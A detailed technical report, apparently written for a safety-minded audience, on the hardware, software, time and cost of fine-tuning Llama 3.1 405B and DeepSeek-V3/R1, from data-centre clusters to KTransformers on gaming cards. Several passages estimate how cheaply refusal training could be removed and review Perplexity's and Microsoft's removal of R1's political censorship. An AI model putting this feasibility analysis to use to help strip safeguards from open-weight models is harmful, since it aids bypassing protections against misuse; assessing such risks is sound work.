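|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake, adapters | 8 H100s | 20 million tokens | about 24 hours | 192 |
| Snowflake, adapters | 16 H100s | 20 million tokens | about 4 hours | 64 |
| Hermes 3 405B, all parameters | 128 H100s | about 1.6 billion tokens | about 16 hours | 2,086 |
| Tülu 3 405B, all parameters | 256 GPUs | reinforcement learning stage only | 46 hours | about 11,800 |
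| Hermes 4 405B, all parameters | 192 B200s | 56 billion tokens | about 16 days | 71,616 |

Nous processed about 750,000 tokens per GPU-hour in the Hermes 3 run. Snowflake's single node processed about 104,000, even though it trained adapters, which takes a third less arithmetic per token than full training. If Hermes 3 had actually used twice the reported GPU-hours, full training on 16 nodes would still have processed more than three times as many tokens per GPU-hour. A small machine's lack of memory slows training. This hardly matters for a job of 20 million tokens, but the 56 billion tokens of Hermes 4 would take more than seven years at the single node's pace.

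Nous and Ai2 have published benchmark results for complete assistants built on the 405B weights, including one with a reasoning ability that Meta's release lacked. Snowflake's only evidence of quality is a comparison of training losses. Its post does not show that adapters trained on one node can produce an assistant comparable to Nous's Hermes or Ai2's Tülu. Judging whether they can requires looking at research on adapters in general.

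Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, made the best-known case for adapters in 2025. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* observes that later training uses much less data than the general training before it and usually covers a narrower range of behaviour. Using a terabit of weights to record what a model learned from a gigabit or a megabit of data therefore seems wasteful. According to Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the work, also called *LoRA Without Regret*, the researchers found that adapters can match full fine-tuning when set up correctly, with about 67 per cent of the computation. This is the expected ratio if adapters use four operations per parameter and full fine-tuning uses six.

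Reading notes on the post, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, list the conditions under which adapters match full fine-tuning: the dataset should be small or medium-sized, the adapters should cover the feed-forward layers as well as attention, and the learning rate should be about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Large batches also hurt adapters more than full fine-tuning, whatever the adapter's rank. Training on a single node meets these conditions fairly well, since Snowflake's adapters cover the feed-forward layers and eight GPUs don't require the batches of 128 that Nous had to accept.

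Baseten, a company that hosts AI models, ran its own comparison of adapters and full fine-tuning on 1,000 to 30,000 examples. Most adapters kept pace at every size, but those of rank 1 and rank 4 fell behind at 30,000 examples, which suggests that they had run out of capacity. Rank 64 is far above those ranks, and 30,000 examples is not far below the size of Snowflake's 20-million-token run. Hermes 4, however, used more than 150 times as many examples as Baseten's largest test, and its 19 billion tokens are well beyond the roughly one gigabit that Thinking Machines had in mind. Full fine-tuning should keep its advantage at that scale.

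Reinforcement learning is different because each attempted answer provides little information beyond whether it was right. The reading notes list it among the cases where adapters do well. If that holds at 405 billion parameters, a group could attempt something like Ai2's third stage without storing gradients and optimizer states for the whole model, although it would still need GPUs to generate the answers.

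Other researchers are less convinced that adapter training is equivalent to full fine-tuning. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) broke the trained weight matrices into their main components and found that the two methods produce very different structures. Two models can therefore score alike on the task they were trained for and still differ internally, which is a reason to test an adapted model on other tasks as well. *LoFT* (Tastan, 2026) still treats ordinary adapters as performing worse than full fine-tuning. Its method makes the optimizer's running averages for the adapter follow those of full training more closely, which narrows the gap substantially but doesn't close it.

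This evidence favours adapters for narrow changes and full training for broad ones. Making a model refuse less often is probably a narrow change, because it affects whether the model answers without adding to what it knows. If so, someone who wanted only to weaken the safeguards of Llama 3.1 405B would have needed one or two nodes for a day. Nous used 24 nodes' worth of newer GPUs for two weeks, along with millions of examples, to turn the model into a strong reasoner.

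Llama 3.1 405B is no longer among the strongest open-weight models, even after such training. In a comparison Teknium and colleagues published in August 2025, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, beat Hermes 4 405B on 15 of 18 benchmarks, including graduate-level science (78.1 against 70.6) and programming (71.8 against 61.4). Qwen3 235B, with little more than half as many parameters, came close to Hermes 4 on science and beat it on programming. Someone who wanted to modify the most capable model would now choose a mixture-of-experts model, and Snowflake's recipe can't be applied to it directly. An eighth of DeepSeek-V3's weights in FP8 takes up 84 GB, more than an 80 GB H100 can hold even before training begins.

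## DeepSeek-V3 and R1 on data-centre clusters

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and its reasoning version, R1, a month later. The two have the same architecture and size, so modifying either takes the same hardware. Both need far less arithmetic per token than Llama 3.1 405B, but in early 2025 they were harder to fine-tune. Snowflake had trained adapters for the Llama model on one node, while a February 2025 recipe for DeepSeek's models took three nodes.

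### FP8 weights and BF16 software

DeepSeek did most of V3's training arithmetic in FP8 and, according to the model card, provides the weights only in that format. In FP8, the model is slightly too large for one 640 GB node. The training software that most people used was designed for BF16 weights, which double the model's size to 1,342 GB, more than two such nodes can hold.

Training in FP8, as DeepSeek had done, was not a realistic alternative for most people, because general-purpose training programs lacked the code that DeepSeek's engineers had written to keep it accurate. Eight bits cover only a narrow range of values, so the engineers divided each weight matrix into blocks of 128 by 128 and gave each block its own scaling factor. They also found that Nvidia's H800 chips kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up FP8 products. In a test on sums of 4,096 products, the error reached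 nearly 2 per cent, so they moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. With these measures, the loss in FP8 stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss in BF16 on two smaller test models, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*.

DeepSeek therefore supplied a short script that multiplies each block of weights by its scaling factor and writes the result in 16 bits. The conversion adds no accuracy, and keeping both versions takes about 2 TB of disk space. Amazon's hosted recipe for R1, which runs on two to four rented nodes, begins with the same conversion, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Customize DeepSeek-R1 671b model using Amazon SageMaker HyperPod recipes* (2025).

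### Sending tokens to the experts

Training software usually places different experts on different GPUs, which is called expert parallelism. In each of V3's 58 expert layers, the GPU holding a token sends a copy to the GPUs that hold the eight experts chosen for it, and those GPUs send back the results. With two exchanges per layer, there are 116 in the forward pass and another 116 in the backward pass. This is called all-to-all communication because every GPU may need to send data to every other GPU.

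V3 represents a token by 7,168 numbers, or about 14 KB in BF16. A pipeline that splits the model by layer sends those 14 KB once across each boundary between stages. If a token's experts sit on four other servers, sending the token's data out and back through 58 layers moves up to 6.7 MB in the forward pass alone. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers and found that communication took about as long as computation. Its links between servers carried 50 GB per second, compared with 160 GB per second inside a server. The engineers limited each token to experts on at most four servers, set aside 20 of each GPU's processing units for communication, and wrote a new pipeline schedule that exchanged one batch of tokens while the GPUs computed another. They did this in a training framework that DeepSeek had built from scratch.

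The router can also favour a few experts, so that the GPUs holding them receive most of the tokens while the others wait. In the worst case, called routing collapse, the router sends nearly all tokens to a handful of experts and the rest stop learning. The older remedy adds a penalty for imbalance to the training loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on a small bias for each expert, which the program adds to the expert's score only when choosing where to send a token. After every training step, it lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underused ones.

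DeepSeek's adjustment kept the load balanced over 14.8 trillion tokens of varied text. A fine-tuning set may consist of thousands of questions on one subject, which could send far more tokens to some experts than to others. A program that lacks the adjustment won't correct this imbalance, and the busiest GPU sets the pace and the memory limit for the whole group.

### Where the adapters go

In a dense model, a developer can simply attach adapters to every large matrix, as Snowflake did. But V3 has 14,848 routed experts (256 in each of 58 layers), each with three matrices.

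The model's published dimensions imply that rank-8 adapters on the attention matrices alone would have about 49 million trained values. Adapters of the same rank on every routed expert would have about 3.3 billion, or 0.5 per cent of the model. At 16 bytes per value, the attention adapters would take less than 1 GB and the expert adapters about 52 GB. Even 52 GB is small compared with the frozen weights, so memory is not the main argument against adapting the experts.

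A better argument is that each expert is trained on little of the data. A fine-tuning set of 5 million tokens gives the average expert about 156,000 tokens, and a rarely used expert gets far fewer. The software also has to manage more than 44,000 pairs of small matrices and keep each pair on the same GPU as its expert.

Attaching adapters only to attention avoids these difficulties. However, the research on adapters discussed earlier found that they match full fine-tuning only when they also cover the feed-forward layers, which in V3 consist almost entirely of experts. A compromise is to adapt the shared expert, because it processes every token and each layer has only one. Attention adapters are plausibly enough to change whether a model refuses, which is a narrow change in behaviour, but none of the set-ups below tests this.

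### Adapters on 24 GPUs

The February 2025 recipe came from HPC-AI, the company behind Colossal-AI, an open-source library for training large models. HPC-AI's *Shocking Release! DeepSeek 671B Fine-Tuning Guide Revealed* describes adapter training for V3 or R1 on 24 H100s in three nodes. The user converts the weights to BF16, prepares a file of example conversations and runs HPC-AI's script. The sample command uses rank-8 adapters. It splits the experts eight ways and the layers into three consecutive groups, so each node can hold one group and the heavy exchange of tokens can stay on the fast links inside the node. Only the small transfers between groups need to cross the network.

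The 24 GPUs have 1,920 GB of memory and the weights take 1,342 GB, which leaves 578 GB, or about 24 GB per GPU. The margin is probably smaller in practice, because under expert parallelism each GPU normally keeps its own copy of the layers that every token uses. These copies would take about 11 GB per GPU on top of nearly 55 GB of experts, for a total of 66 GB. The remaining 14 GB has to hold the adapters, activations and communication buffers.

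That may be why the sample command uses sequences of only 256 tokens, although HPC-AI gives no reason. This is fewer than 200 English words, enough for a short question and answer. R1 often writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, and training on examples that long would need more memory or a different layout.

Sources disagree on whether the recipe already offloads data to host memory. The cloud company Runpod lists CPU offloading among the techniques behind the 24-GPU figure. According to Colossal-AI's documentation, however, the sample command does not use it, and turning it on would lower the hardware requirement further but slow training somewhat. Neither source gives a figure for the reduction. Offloading the adapters' optimizer states would save little memory, because there are few of them. Moving the experts into host memory saves far more, and the KTransformers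 project later used that approach to train adapters for DeepSeek-V3 on consumer graphics cards.

To show that the training works, HPC-AI provides a chart of the loss falling during a run. It reports no running time or test scores. At 2 dollars per GPU-hour, the three nodes cost 48 dollars an hour, so a group with 10,000 dollars could rent them for more than eight days.

### Full training on 32 servers

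In March 2025 the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Beijing Wenge Technology published code for changing all 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3 and R1. ScienceOne-AI's *DeepSeek-V3/R1-617B Full Parameter Fine-Tuning Guide* (2025) describes a cluster of 32 servers, each with eight H100s and 2 TB of host memory, and 100 TB of shared storage (the title misprints 671B as 617B). The team trained on about 100,000 examples with a context of 32,000 tokens.

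It used ZeRO's third stage rather than expert parallelism, sending the weights to the GPUs that hold the tokens. This is simpler to program, because the code can treat V3 almost like a dense model. But every GPU receives all 671 billion parameters twice per step, including experts that few of its tokens use. Long sequences make this less wasteful, because each transfer of weights then serves more tokens.

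A second technique, sequence parallelism, divides a single long text among several GPUs. The team listed which combinations ran and which exhausted the GPUs' memory:

| Servers | GPUs sharing one sequence | Sequences per GPU batch | Offloading to host memory | GPU memory used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 2 | yes | about 30 GB |
| 32 | 4 | 1 | yes | about 25 GB |
| 32 | 4 | 2 | yes | about 74 GB (recommended) |
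| 32 | 1 | 2 | yes | out of memory |
| 32 | 4 | 1 | no | out of memory |

Training failed in the last row even though 32 servers have 20.5 TB of GPU memory and full training needs 10.7 TB. Sharding reduces the 10.7 TB to 42 GB per GPU, but a GPU needs another 23 GB when it collects one expert layer's weights in BF16. Activation checkpoints for a quarter of a 32,000-token sequence add about 7 GB. The remaining 8 GB or so was evidently too little for gradients in transit, the final scores over the vocabulary and wasted gaps in memory.

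With offloading, 16 servers were enough, one fewer than the 17 estimated by simple division. The 32-bit weights and running averages take up about 8 TB, and 16 servers of this kind have 32 TB of host memory. A cluster with enough host memory can therefore train the whole model with fewer GPUs, although ScienceOne-AI does not report how much offloading slowed training.

Each intermediate checkpoint takes up about 7.4 TB because it includes the optimizer's data as well as the model. Converting a checkpoint into the format that common programs read requires so much host memory that the team recommends setting aside 8 TB of disk to serve as extra, very slow memory. Running the finished model in BF16 takes four servers.

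The evidence of success is again a training loss, which fell from about 3.5 to about 1.2 in one pass over the data. At a loss of 3.5, the model was on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 33 equally likely ones, which is surprisingly poor for a model that already reasoned well. The examples may have been unusual, or the rewritten code may have behaved slightly differently from DeepSeek's. Without test scores before and after training, it's hard to tell how much of the improvement was new learning.

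### Reinforcement learning on 96 GPUs

For reinforcement learning, the hardware has to generate answers as well as train the model, as in Ai2's work on Llama 3.1 405B. verl, an open-source library for this kind of training, supports DeepSeek-V3 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers each problem several times, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Because GRPO compares scores with this average, it does not need the second large network that some older methods train alongside the model to predict scores.

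The smallest configuration in verl's *Training DeepSeek 671b* (2025) has 96 Nvidia H20s in twelve nodes, with 1.6 TB of host memory per node. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market. It is slower than the H100 but has more memory, 96 GB rather than 80 GB. Together the 96 chips have 9.2 TB, less than the 10.7 TB that full-parameter training needs by the usual count. The GPUs must also hold the model in a form suited to generating answers, and the stored context for those answers.

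Host memory makes up for the shortage. This configuration offloads the optimizer entirely to the host, where its data takes up about 670 GB of memory per node. The rest of the 1.6 TB presumably holds weights and gradients that the GPUs offload while generating text, though verl gives no breakdown. With 128 GPUs, only half of the optimizer load goes to host memory, and with 256, none does.

One round on the 96 GPUs took 1,700 seconds, including 1,050 seconds generating answers that averaged 1,960 tokens. During training, the GPUs ran at 19 per cent of their rated speed, about half the efficiency Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B. A hundred rounds would take 47 hours and about 4,500 GPU-hours, or 9,000 dollars at 2 dollars per GPU-hour. A small group could just about afford one such run if nothing went wrong. Longer answers, which reasoning models tend to produce, would make each round slower.

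### Perplexity's R1 1776

These guides show that people could run the training, but not that they could change what the model would answer without reducing its abilities. Within months of R1's release, two American companies showed that this could be done.

R1 avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors, or repeated its official positions on them. In February 2025 Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, released a modified version that answers questions on these subjects. *R1 1776*, the model card published with the weights, describes the purpose as removing Chinese Communist Party censorship.

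DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes how Perplexity removed Chinese censorship from R1. Human experts identified about 300 censored topics, and Perplexity built a classifier to find text about them in several languages. It used the classifier to select 40,000 prompts, wrote factual answers with reasoning in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned R1 on the pairs. Finding good answers was one of the hardest parts, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, and Perplexity did not disclose where it got them.

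Perplexity tested R1 1776 on about 1,000 prompts, with human and AI judges. R1 censored its answers to around 85 per cent of them, while R1 1776 censored none. R1 1776's scores on general knowledge, reading and mathematics were within a few tenths of a percentage point of R1's, except on the AIME 2024 competition problems, where it scored 79.8 per cent and R1 scored 80.96. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a gap of about one point could easily be chance.

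Neither Perplexity's model card nor the two accounts of the work states what hardware was used, how long the training ran, or whether the company trained adapters or all the parameters. If each of the 40,000 examples had 2,000 tokens, training all the parameters would take roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 12 hours on one H100 at the speed Meta reached. If each GPU in a cluster ran at an eighth of that speed, the training would need about 100 GPU-hours, which would cost about 200 dollars. The company also had to pay for the cluster while its engineers got the software working, and for the people who chose topics and checked answers. These expenses were probably much larger than the cost of the final run.

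### Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft modified the same model two months later, with more than ten times as many examples. Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues describe fine-tuning R1 on about 350,000 examples about blocked topics. They collected keywords, turned them into questions, translated the questions into several languages, and generated answers with R1 and Microsoft's internal models. They added 110,000 safety examples from Ai2's Tülu 3 data, which teach a model to decline harmful requests.

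The team therefore sought to reduce refusals on blocked topics and increase them on requests for help with crime. In its examples, the new model discusses the pros and cons of population control, which falls under a blocked topic, but declines to write a script for a romance scam. The original R1 answered the scam request with a step-by-step outline labelled "educational", which suggests that its safeguards against ordinary crime were already weak.

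Microsoft tested 3,300 prompts on blocked topics in 11 languages. MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3 per cent, 2.2 times the rate of the original R1, which must therefore have answered about 45 per cent. Perplexity's figures imply that R1 answered about 15 per cent of Perplexity's test prompts without censorship. The two companies used different prompts and definitions, and the measured extent of R1's censorship evidently depends a good deal on both.

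These tests also provide an outside check on R1 1776, though a competitor ran them. R1 1776 answered 99.1 per cent of Microsoft's prompts, which supports Perplexity's main claim. However, Hassan and colleagues found its answers less satisfactory, probably because many followed a template and did not quite address the question. Microsoft's model card, *MAI-DS-R1*, also reports that R1 1776 had become significantly worse at school mathematics problems in Chinese. The four public benchmarks in Perplexity's comparison had not revealed this. A modifier who runs only a few familiar tests can miss damage elsewhere, in this case in the language most closely tied to the censored material.

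MAI-DS-R1 produced harmful content less than half as often as either of the other two models on 320 requests from HarmBench, a public test of whether models assist with harmful tasks. Microsoft reports that MAI-DS-R1 matched the original model in general reasoning.

Microsoft's announcement, model card and data summary give no hardware figures. Microsoft (2025) dates its first use of the data for training to March 2025 and the release to April, so the training took less than two months. The announcement credits 21 people with post-training and evaluation and another 12 with making the model run efficiently. At 2,000 tokens per example, one pass over the 460,000 examples would take about 140 H100-hours at Meta's speed. That much computing is trivial for Microsoft and affordable for a small group, but a small group would struggle to match the staff.

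Both companies set out to remove political censorship from R1, and neither tried to make it assist with weapons or crime. The results are still relevant to safeguards in general, because DeepSeek trained both political and safety refusals into the same weights. Tens of thousands of examples were enough to remove the political refusals almost completely, with little measured loss of ability. The results don't show whether safety refusals would be as easy to remove from a model with stronger safety training than R1.

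### What the software now handles

At V3's release, DeepSeek warned that Transformers, the standard Hugging Face library for loading models, did not yet support it directly. When ScienceOne's team began work, it had to write its own training version of the model from DeepSeek's paper and the code for the older V2, then overwrite parts of an existing training program. A group without people who could work out the architecture from a paper could not have continued.

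Users no longer need to write their own model code and instead choose settings that suit their cluster. Colossal-AI provides a script for adapters, and verl lists tested settings for DeepSeek-V3 on 96 to 512 GPUs and for the smaller Qwen3 235B on as few as 32. vLLM's *DeepSeek R1 with 128xH100* is a ready-made example for sixteen nodes. According to Runpod, NVIDIA's NeMo handles FP8 and splits experts without custom code.

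Converting the weights between formats is still awkward. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V3*, a guide for its reinforcement learning software, has the user download the FP8 weights, which it warns can take hours, and convert them to BF16 with DeepSeek's original script. An earlier version of the guide also had the user delete the quantization settings by hand and switch off the multi-token prediction module, which helps the model predict several tokens ahead. DeepSeek counts this module as 14 billion parameters on top of the main model's 671 billion. verl also disables it. The main model works without the module, but someone who later wants the faster text generation it allows will have a module that was not updated during the new training.

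Some programs need a further conversion for their own file format. Verl's support for V3 and the 128-GPU example both use Megatron, NVIDIA's library for splitting very large models. Megatron can't read the model's dimensions automatically, so the example supplies them in a separate settings file. These steps work when the versions match, but a run can fail at any of them before training begins.

Quantized experts also cause a problem after training. Someone may train an adapter in BF16, merge it into the weights and then convert the model back to FP8 so that it runs on less hardware. Runpod warns that this reduces accuracy, since rounding to eight bits can erase part of a small change to the weights. One remedy is to simulate the rounding during training so that the adapter is adjusted for it. Another is to serve the model in BF16, which doubles the memory every later user needs.

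Uneven use of experts is the problem that better-packaged software is least likely to fix, because it depends on the data. Ready-made settings spread the experts evenly across the GPUs, but they can't guarantee that the model will use those experts evenly on a specialised dataset.

In a March 2026 discussion that addiefoote8 started on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, a member of the start-up Workshop Labs called the open-source software for big models "surprisingly pretty abysmal". His company was promoting its own training code, which gave him a reason to criticise the alternatives. Runpod advises customers to test their data and settings on a small model with one GPU first, because a mistake that costs a few dollars there costs far more three hours into a 24-GPU run. A small model without experts can expose errors in the data, but it won't show whether the large model's experts fit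 on the cluster or receive a balanced load.

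## DeepSeek-V3 on consumer graphics cards

The 24-GPU recipe for DeepSeek-V3 needs so many GPUs mainly to store the experts. On 4 November 2025, a group of developers that included the MadSys Lab at Tsinghua University released software that keeps the experts in host memory and trains adapters for the model on one machine with two GPUs. The software combines two free programs: LLaMA-Factory, which reads the data and settings and runs the training, and KTransformers, which does the heavy computation on the GPUs and CPU. KVCache-AI's *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration* describes the design and reports the measurements.

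KTransformers was first built to run large models. In February 2025, TechNode (2025) reported that it could run the full DeepSeek-R1 on a machine with one 24 GB graphics card, a Xeon server CPU and 1 TB of host memory. The developers gave 382 GB as the minimum host memory. Running a model requires only the forward pass, but to train adapters, the CPU also had to backpropagate gradients through the experts. Code for that appeared nine months later.

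### Attention on the cards, experts in host memory

The graphics cards hold the attention layers. The routed experts, about 98 per cent of the parameters, stay in host memory, where the main processor runs them. In each expert layer, the card computes attention and sends the result to the processor, which runs the chosen experts and sends back their combined output. For a text of 512 tokens, this transfers about 7 MB in each direction. Sending the layer's experts to the card instead would transfer about 23 GB.

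PyTorch normally records every operation of the forward pass so it can work backwards through them. With 256 experts per layer, that record would be very large. The developers therefore present each expert layer to PyTorch as one operation and supply their own code for its forward and backward calculations on the processor.

In the forward pass, an expert's matrix *W* turns an input *x* into *Wx*. In the backward pass, the program uses the gradient *g* of the error with respect to that output to calculate the gradient with respect to the input, which is *W*ᵀ*g*. *W*ᵀ, the transpose, is *W* with its rows and columns exchanged. Rearranging billions of numbers at every step would take a lot of time, so KTransformers calculates the transposes once, when it loads the model, and keeps them. This works because the experts are frozen. In full-parameter training, every update would make the stored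 transposes out of date. KTransformers also saves some intermediate results from the forward pass to avoid recalculating them.

Gradients have to pass through the experts even if the experts have no adapters, because the error signal must travel back through all the later layers to reach the attention adapters in the early ones. The 2025 notes describe adapters on the attention matrices and mention none on the routed experts. A rebuilt version released in April 2026 adds adapter support to the expert code, according to KVCache-AI's release notes, *KTransformers v0.6.1*.

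With several cards, KTransformers builds each layer directly on the card that a rules file assigns it to, which replaces the usual copying of the whole model to every card. An example in the project's manual, KVCache-AI's *KTransformers*, puts 30 layers of a 60-layer model on each of two cards. The cards exchange only the intermediate results at the boundary between the two sets of layers, so they don't need NVLink.

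Server boards with two processors raise a similar problem, since each processor reaches its own memory faster than the other's. LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025) reports that storing each slice of an expert in the memory of the processor that uses it made text generation up to 63 per cent faster. The training code includes similar optimisations, but KVCache-AI gives no separate figure for them.

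### Forty tokens a second

KVCache-AI measured 40.35 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V3. One update on 16 sequences of 512 tokens took 203 seconds. The run used about 70 GB of GPU memory across the cards and 1.2 to 1.3 TB of host memory.

At that speed, one pass through 10,000 examples of 512 tokens takes about 35 hours, and the three passes in the manual's sample settings would take four and a half days. A day and a half is a minor inconvenience for a single change, but larger projects would take much longer. If Perplexity's 40,000 examples averaged 2,000 tokens, as assumed earlier, one pass would take 23 days on this machine. At the same average length, Microsoft's 460,000 examples would take almost nine months.

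The main processor is slow at this work, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the time. It sustained about 18 trillion operations per second on the experts, compared with the 400 trillion that Meta got from each H100. By KVCache-AI's formula, the experts need 55.8 trillion operations for each sequence of 512 tokens, so 16 sequences should take about 50 seconds. The notes don't break down the other 150 seconds, which presumably went on attention, data transfers and waiting. Better software could therefore have made the same machine considerably faster. The speed also depends a lot on the settings. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a related model with 14 billion parameters, the notes give 530 tokens per second in one table and 228 in another.

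The figure for host memory is a little puzzling, because one BF16 copy of the experts takes about 1.3 TB and storing transposes in the same format would double that. Two 8-bit copies would fit, and one of the manual's sample rule files selects 8-bit arithmetic for the experts. KVCache-AI doesn't say which format the measured run used. If it used 8-bit, the adapters were trained with the experts' weights slightly rounded.

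### What the adapters changed

The developers first trained the model on 10,000 dialogues in the voice of a cat-girl character, and show sample answers in which it keeps that voice. They then used two scored tests. One requires replies in an exaggerated "translated" tone, and the other, AfriMed-QA, consists of medical questions from African countries. BLEU-1 measures how many words of an answer also occur in a reference answer.

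| Test | V2-Lite (14B) before | V2-Lite after | DeepSeek-V3 before | DeepSeek-V3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated tone, BLEU-1 | 20.7 | 35.4 | 8.5 | 37.0 |
| Medical short answers, BLEU-1 | 13.6 | 35.9 | 12.8 | 42.4 |
| Medical multiple choice, correct answers | 6.5% | 48.1% | 58.3% | 79.3% |

The adapters clearly changed how DeepSeek-V3 answers, but it is less certain that they taught it much medicine. V2-Lite's first score of 6.5 per cent is far below what guessing would normally achieve on multiple-choice questions, so the model must often have failed to answer in the required form. Some of its later gain probably came from learning that form, and the same may be true of DeepSeek-V3. BLEU has a related weakness, since a correct answer in unexpected words scores badly.

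The small model ended up within two points of the large one on tone, so anyone who only wants to change a model's tone has little reason to buy 1.3 TB of memory. The large model's advantage was on the medical questions, where it could use its existing knowledge.

Most of the tests used a single dataset with no more than 20,000 examples. KVCache-AI presents the results as evidence that the system works, and says that stronger claims would need more data, more languages and repeated runs. The notes don't report whether the trained model lost other abilities, as Microsoft found R1 1776 had in Chinese mathematics. None of the tests measures refusals. We can only infer from the style results that the same set-up could probably weaken them, since a change of tone is about as narrow as a change in willingness to answer.

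### How much of the machine is consumer hardware

According to the notes, two to four RTX 4090 cards are enough, and the manual uses the term "commodity hardware". The RTX 4090 is a gaming card that Nvidia sells with 24 GB of memory, but the evaluation used two aftermarket conversions with 48 GB each. Two standard cards have 48 GB in total, too little for the 70 GB that the run needed. Three would leave only 2 GB free, so four is the realistic minimum. The layers outside the experts take only about 30 GB in BF16, so a program that used less memory might run on two cards, but KVCache-AI has published no such run for DeepSeek-V3. The later KTransformers project page lists four RTX 4090s and about 80 GB.

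The rest of the machine was server hardware. The processor was an Intel Xeon Platinum 8488C, which has instructions for multiplying matrices, called AMX. The manual lists AMX for Intel's Sapphire Rapids generation of 2023 and later, and recommends it for training. Processors without AMX can use a slower method, but the notes give no training speed for it. An ordinary desktop motherboard takes at most about 256 GB of memory, a fifth of what the run used, so the buyer also needs a server board with many memory slots.

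Second-hand accounts have made the requirements sound even smaller. Both noze's *KTransformers* and KOCPC describe the newer set-up as four RTX 4090s with roughly 80 GB of "total memory". In the project's table, the 80 GB is GPU memory only, and host memory is additional.

The model needs so much host memory partly because of the format of its weights. DeepSeek publishes them in FP8, but Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* that CPUs have no FP8 units. Programs must therefore convert the weights to BF16, which doubles their size, or compress them to another format. Wang and colleagues wrote code that runs the original FP8 model at 21.5 tokens per second on server CPUs with one or two RTX 5090s, but they did not train the model.

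One of their techniques could still be useful for training. When their system processes a long prompt, it streams the experts through the graphics card instead of computing them on the processor, and reaches 1,200 tokens per second with a single card. Training also processes whole texts at once, so a training program built this way might well exceed 40 tokens per second, even with the added work of the backward pass.

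### The price of host memory

Moving the experts to host memory made sense because host memory was cheap. Wang and colleagues put its price at about 3 dollars per gigabyte, a tenth of the price of memory on data-centre GPUs. According to TechRadar's *DRAM prices set to almost double by March 2026*, server memory prices barely moved in the first three quarters of 2025, then rose abruptly in the fourth, when the KTransformers result came out.

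Such a machine usually uses 64 GB server memory modules. AIGazine, citing the market research firm Counterpoint, puts the price of one at about 255 dollars in the third quarter of 2025 and 450 dollars in the fourth. GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soar up to 90% in Q1 2026* (2026), also citing Counterpoint, reports a further rise of 80 to 90 per cent in early 2026, led by server memory. NAND Research's *Memory & NAND Flash Crisis* (2026) gives a projected rise of 58 to 63 per cent in contract prices for the second quarter. The table applies these percentages to the 450-dollar module.

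| Quarter | One 64 GB module | 24 modules (1,536 GB) | 12 modules (768 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $255 | $6,100 | $3,100 |
| Q4 2025 | $450 | $10,800 | $5,400 |
| Q1 2026 (estimate) | $810–855 | $19,400–20,500 | $9,700–10,300 |
| Q2 2026 (projection) | $1,280–1,390 | $30,700–33,400 | $15,400–16,700 |

These estimates are rough because the percentages cover memory in general and come mostly from contracts with large customers. An individual buying two dozen modules would probably pay more. In May 2026, NAND Research saw no credible prospect of relief soon and expected no meaningful production from new factories before late 2027 or 2028. A buyer in autumn 2026 can therefore expect to pay at least the second-quarter price of around 20 dollars per gigabyte, which is about three times the price when the KTransformers result appeared and five times the price of the summer before.

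Four RTX 4090s would cost 6,400 dollars at their original list price, and a server processor, board, power supply and case perhaps another 5,000. With 1,536 GB of memory, the complete machine would cost about 42,000 to 45,000 dollars, compared with about 22,000 in late 2025. Memory modules of 64 GB and above are also among the hardest server components to find anywhere, according to the parts distributor Fusion Worldwide, because AI data centres are buying them too.

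The April 2026 version of KTransformers offset part of the increase. KVCache-AI reports that this version needs about half as much host memory as before, though only in the set-up it tested. If the same holds for DeepSeek-V3, 768 GB would be enough, and the machine would cost about 27,000 or 28,000 dollars. That is still more than the full-sized machine cost when the result first came out. The same money would rent the three nodes of the 24-GPU recipe for more than three weeks.

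Neither the individual with a workstation nor the small group with 10,000 dollars could buy this machine new. The people who gained most already had a large server and would only need to add graphics cards. They include university laboratories, companies, and hobbyists who bought used equipment before the shortage.

### Newer models and versions

KTransformers has kept up well with new models, but it supports more of them for running than for training. KVCache-AI's *KTransformers v0.4.2* added fine-tuning for Qwen3's mixture-of-experts models. The project's list of updates shows fine-tuning tutorials for two models with about a trillion parameters, Kimi-K2-Thinking in November 2025 and Kimi-K2.5 in January 2026. In December 2025 the developers added preference training by DPO. The list also has February 2026 tutorials for GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.5, but marks neither as a fine-tuning tutorial.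 According to KVCache-AI's *KTransformers v0.6.2*, the developers tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight RTX 5090s, but only for running it.

The software has also become easier to use. In 2025 users had to pick a package that matched their versions of Python and PyTorch, and install several other components by hand. Since April 2026 they have been able to install the training software as ordinary Python packages. KVCache-AI's *KT-FT Fine-Tuning and Inference Loop* (2026) describes a script that converts the training output for Qwen3.5 models into a single adapter that a standard serving program can load.

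It's hard to tell how much faster training has become. KVCache-AI reports 6 to 12 times the speed of ZeRO-Offload, an older method of keeping training data in host memory, but only under its own benchmark settings. The project page lists 3.7 iterations per second for DeepSeek-V3 on four RTX 4090s, but not how much text an iteration contains. If an iteration were one sequence of 512 tokens, the processor would have to perform over 200 trillion operations per second on the experts, more than ten times what the developers measured in 2025. An iteration must therefore be smaller, and 40 tokens per second remains the only speed for DeepSeek-V3 that one can convert into hours of training.

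### Desktops with unified memory

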